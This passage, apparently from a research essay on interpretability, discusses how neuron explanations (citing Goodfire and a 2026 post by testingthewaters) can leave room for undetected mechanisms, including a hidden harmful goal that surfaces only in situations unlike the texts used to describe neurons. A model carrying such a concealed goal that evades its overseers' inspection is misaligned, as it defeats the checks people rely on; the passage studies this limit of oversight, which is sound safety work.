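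These results make a nearly complete account of neurons look much more achievable than it did in 2023, though explaining each neuron does not yet explain how they work together. The unexplained neurons still matter for any claim that a model lacks a particular mechanism. In a model with a million neurons, 2% to 4% would be 20,000 to 40,000, more than enough to contain a mechanism that nobody has noticed.

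Harmful behaviour could also come from neurons that have been explained. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Researchers describe a neuron by studying the texts that activate it. If a harmful goal affects the model only in situations unlike any of those texts, the descriptions of the neurons involved could all be accurate for the data examined without revealing the goal.
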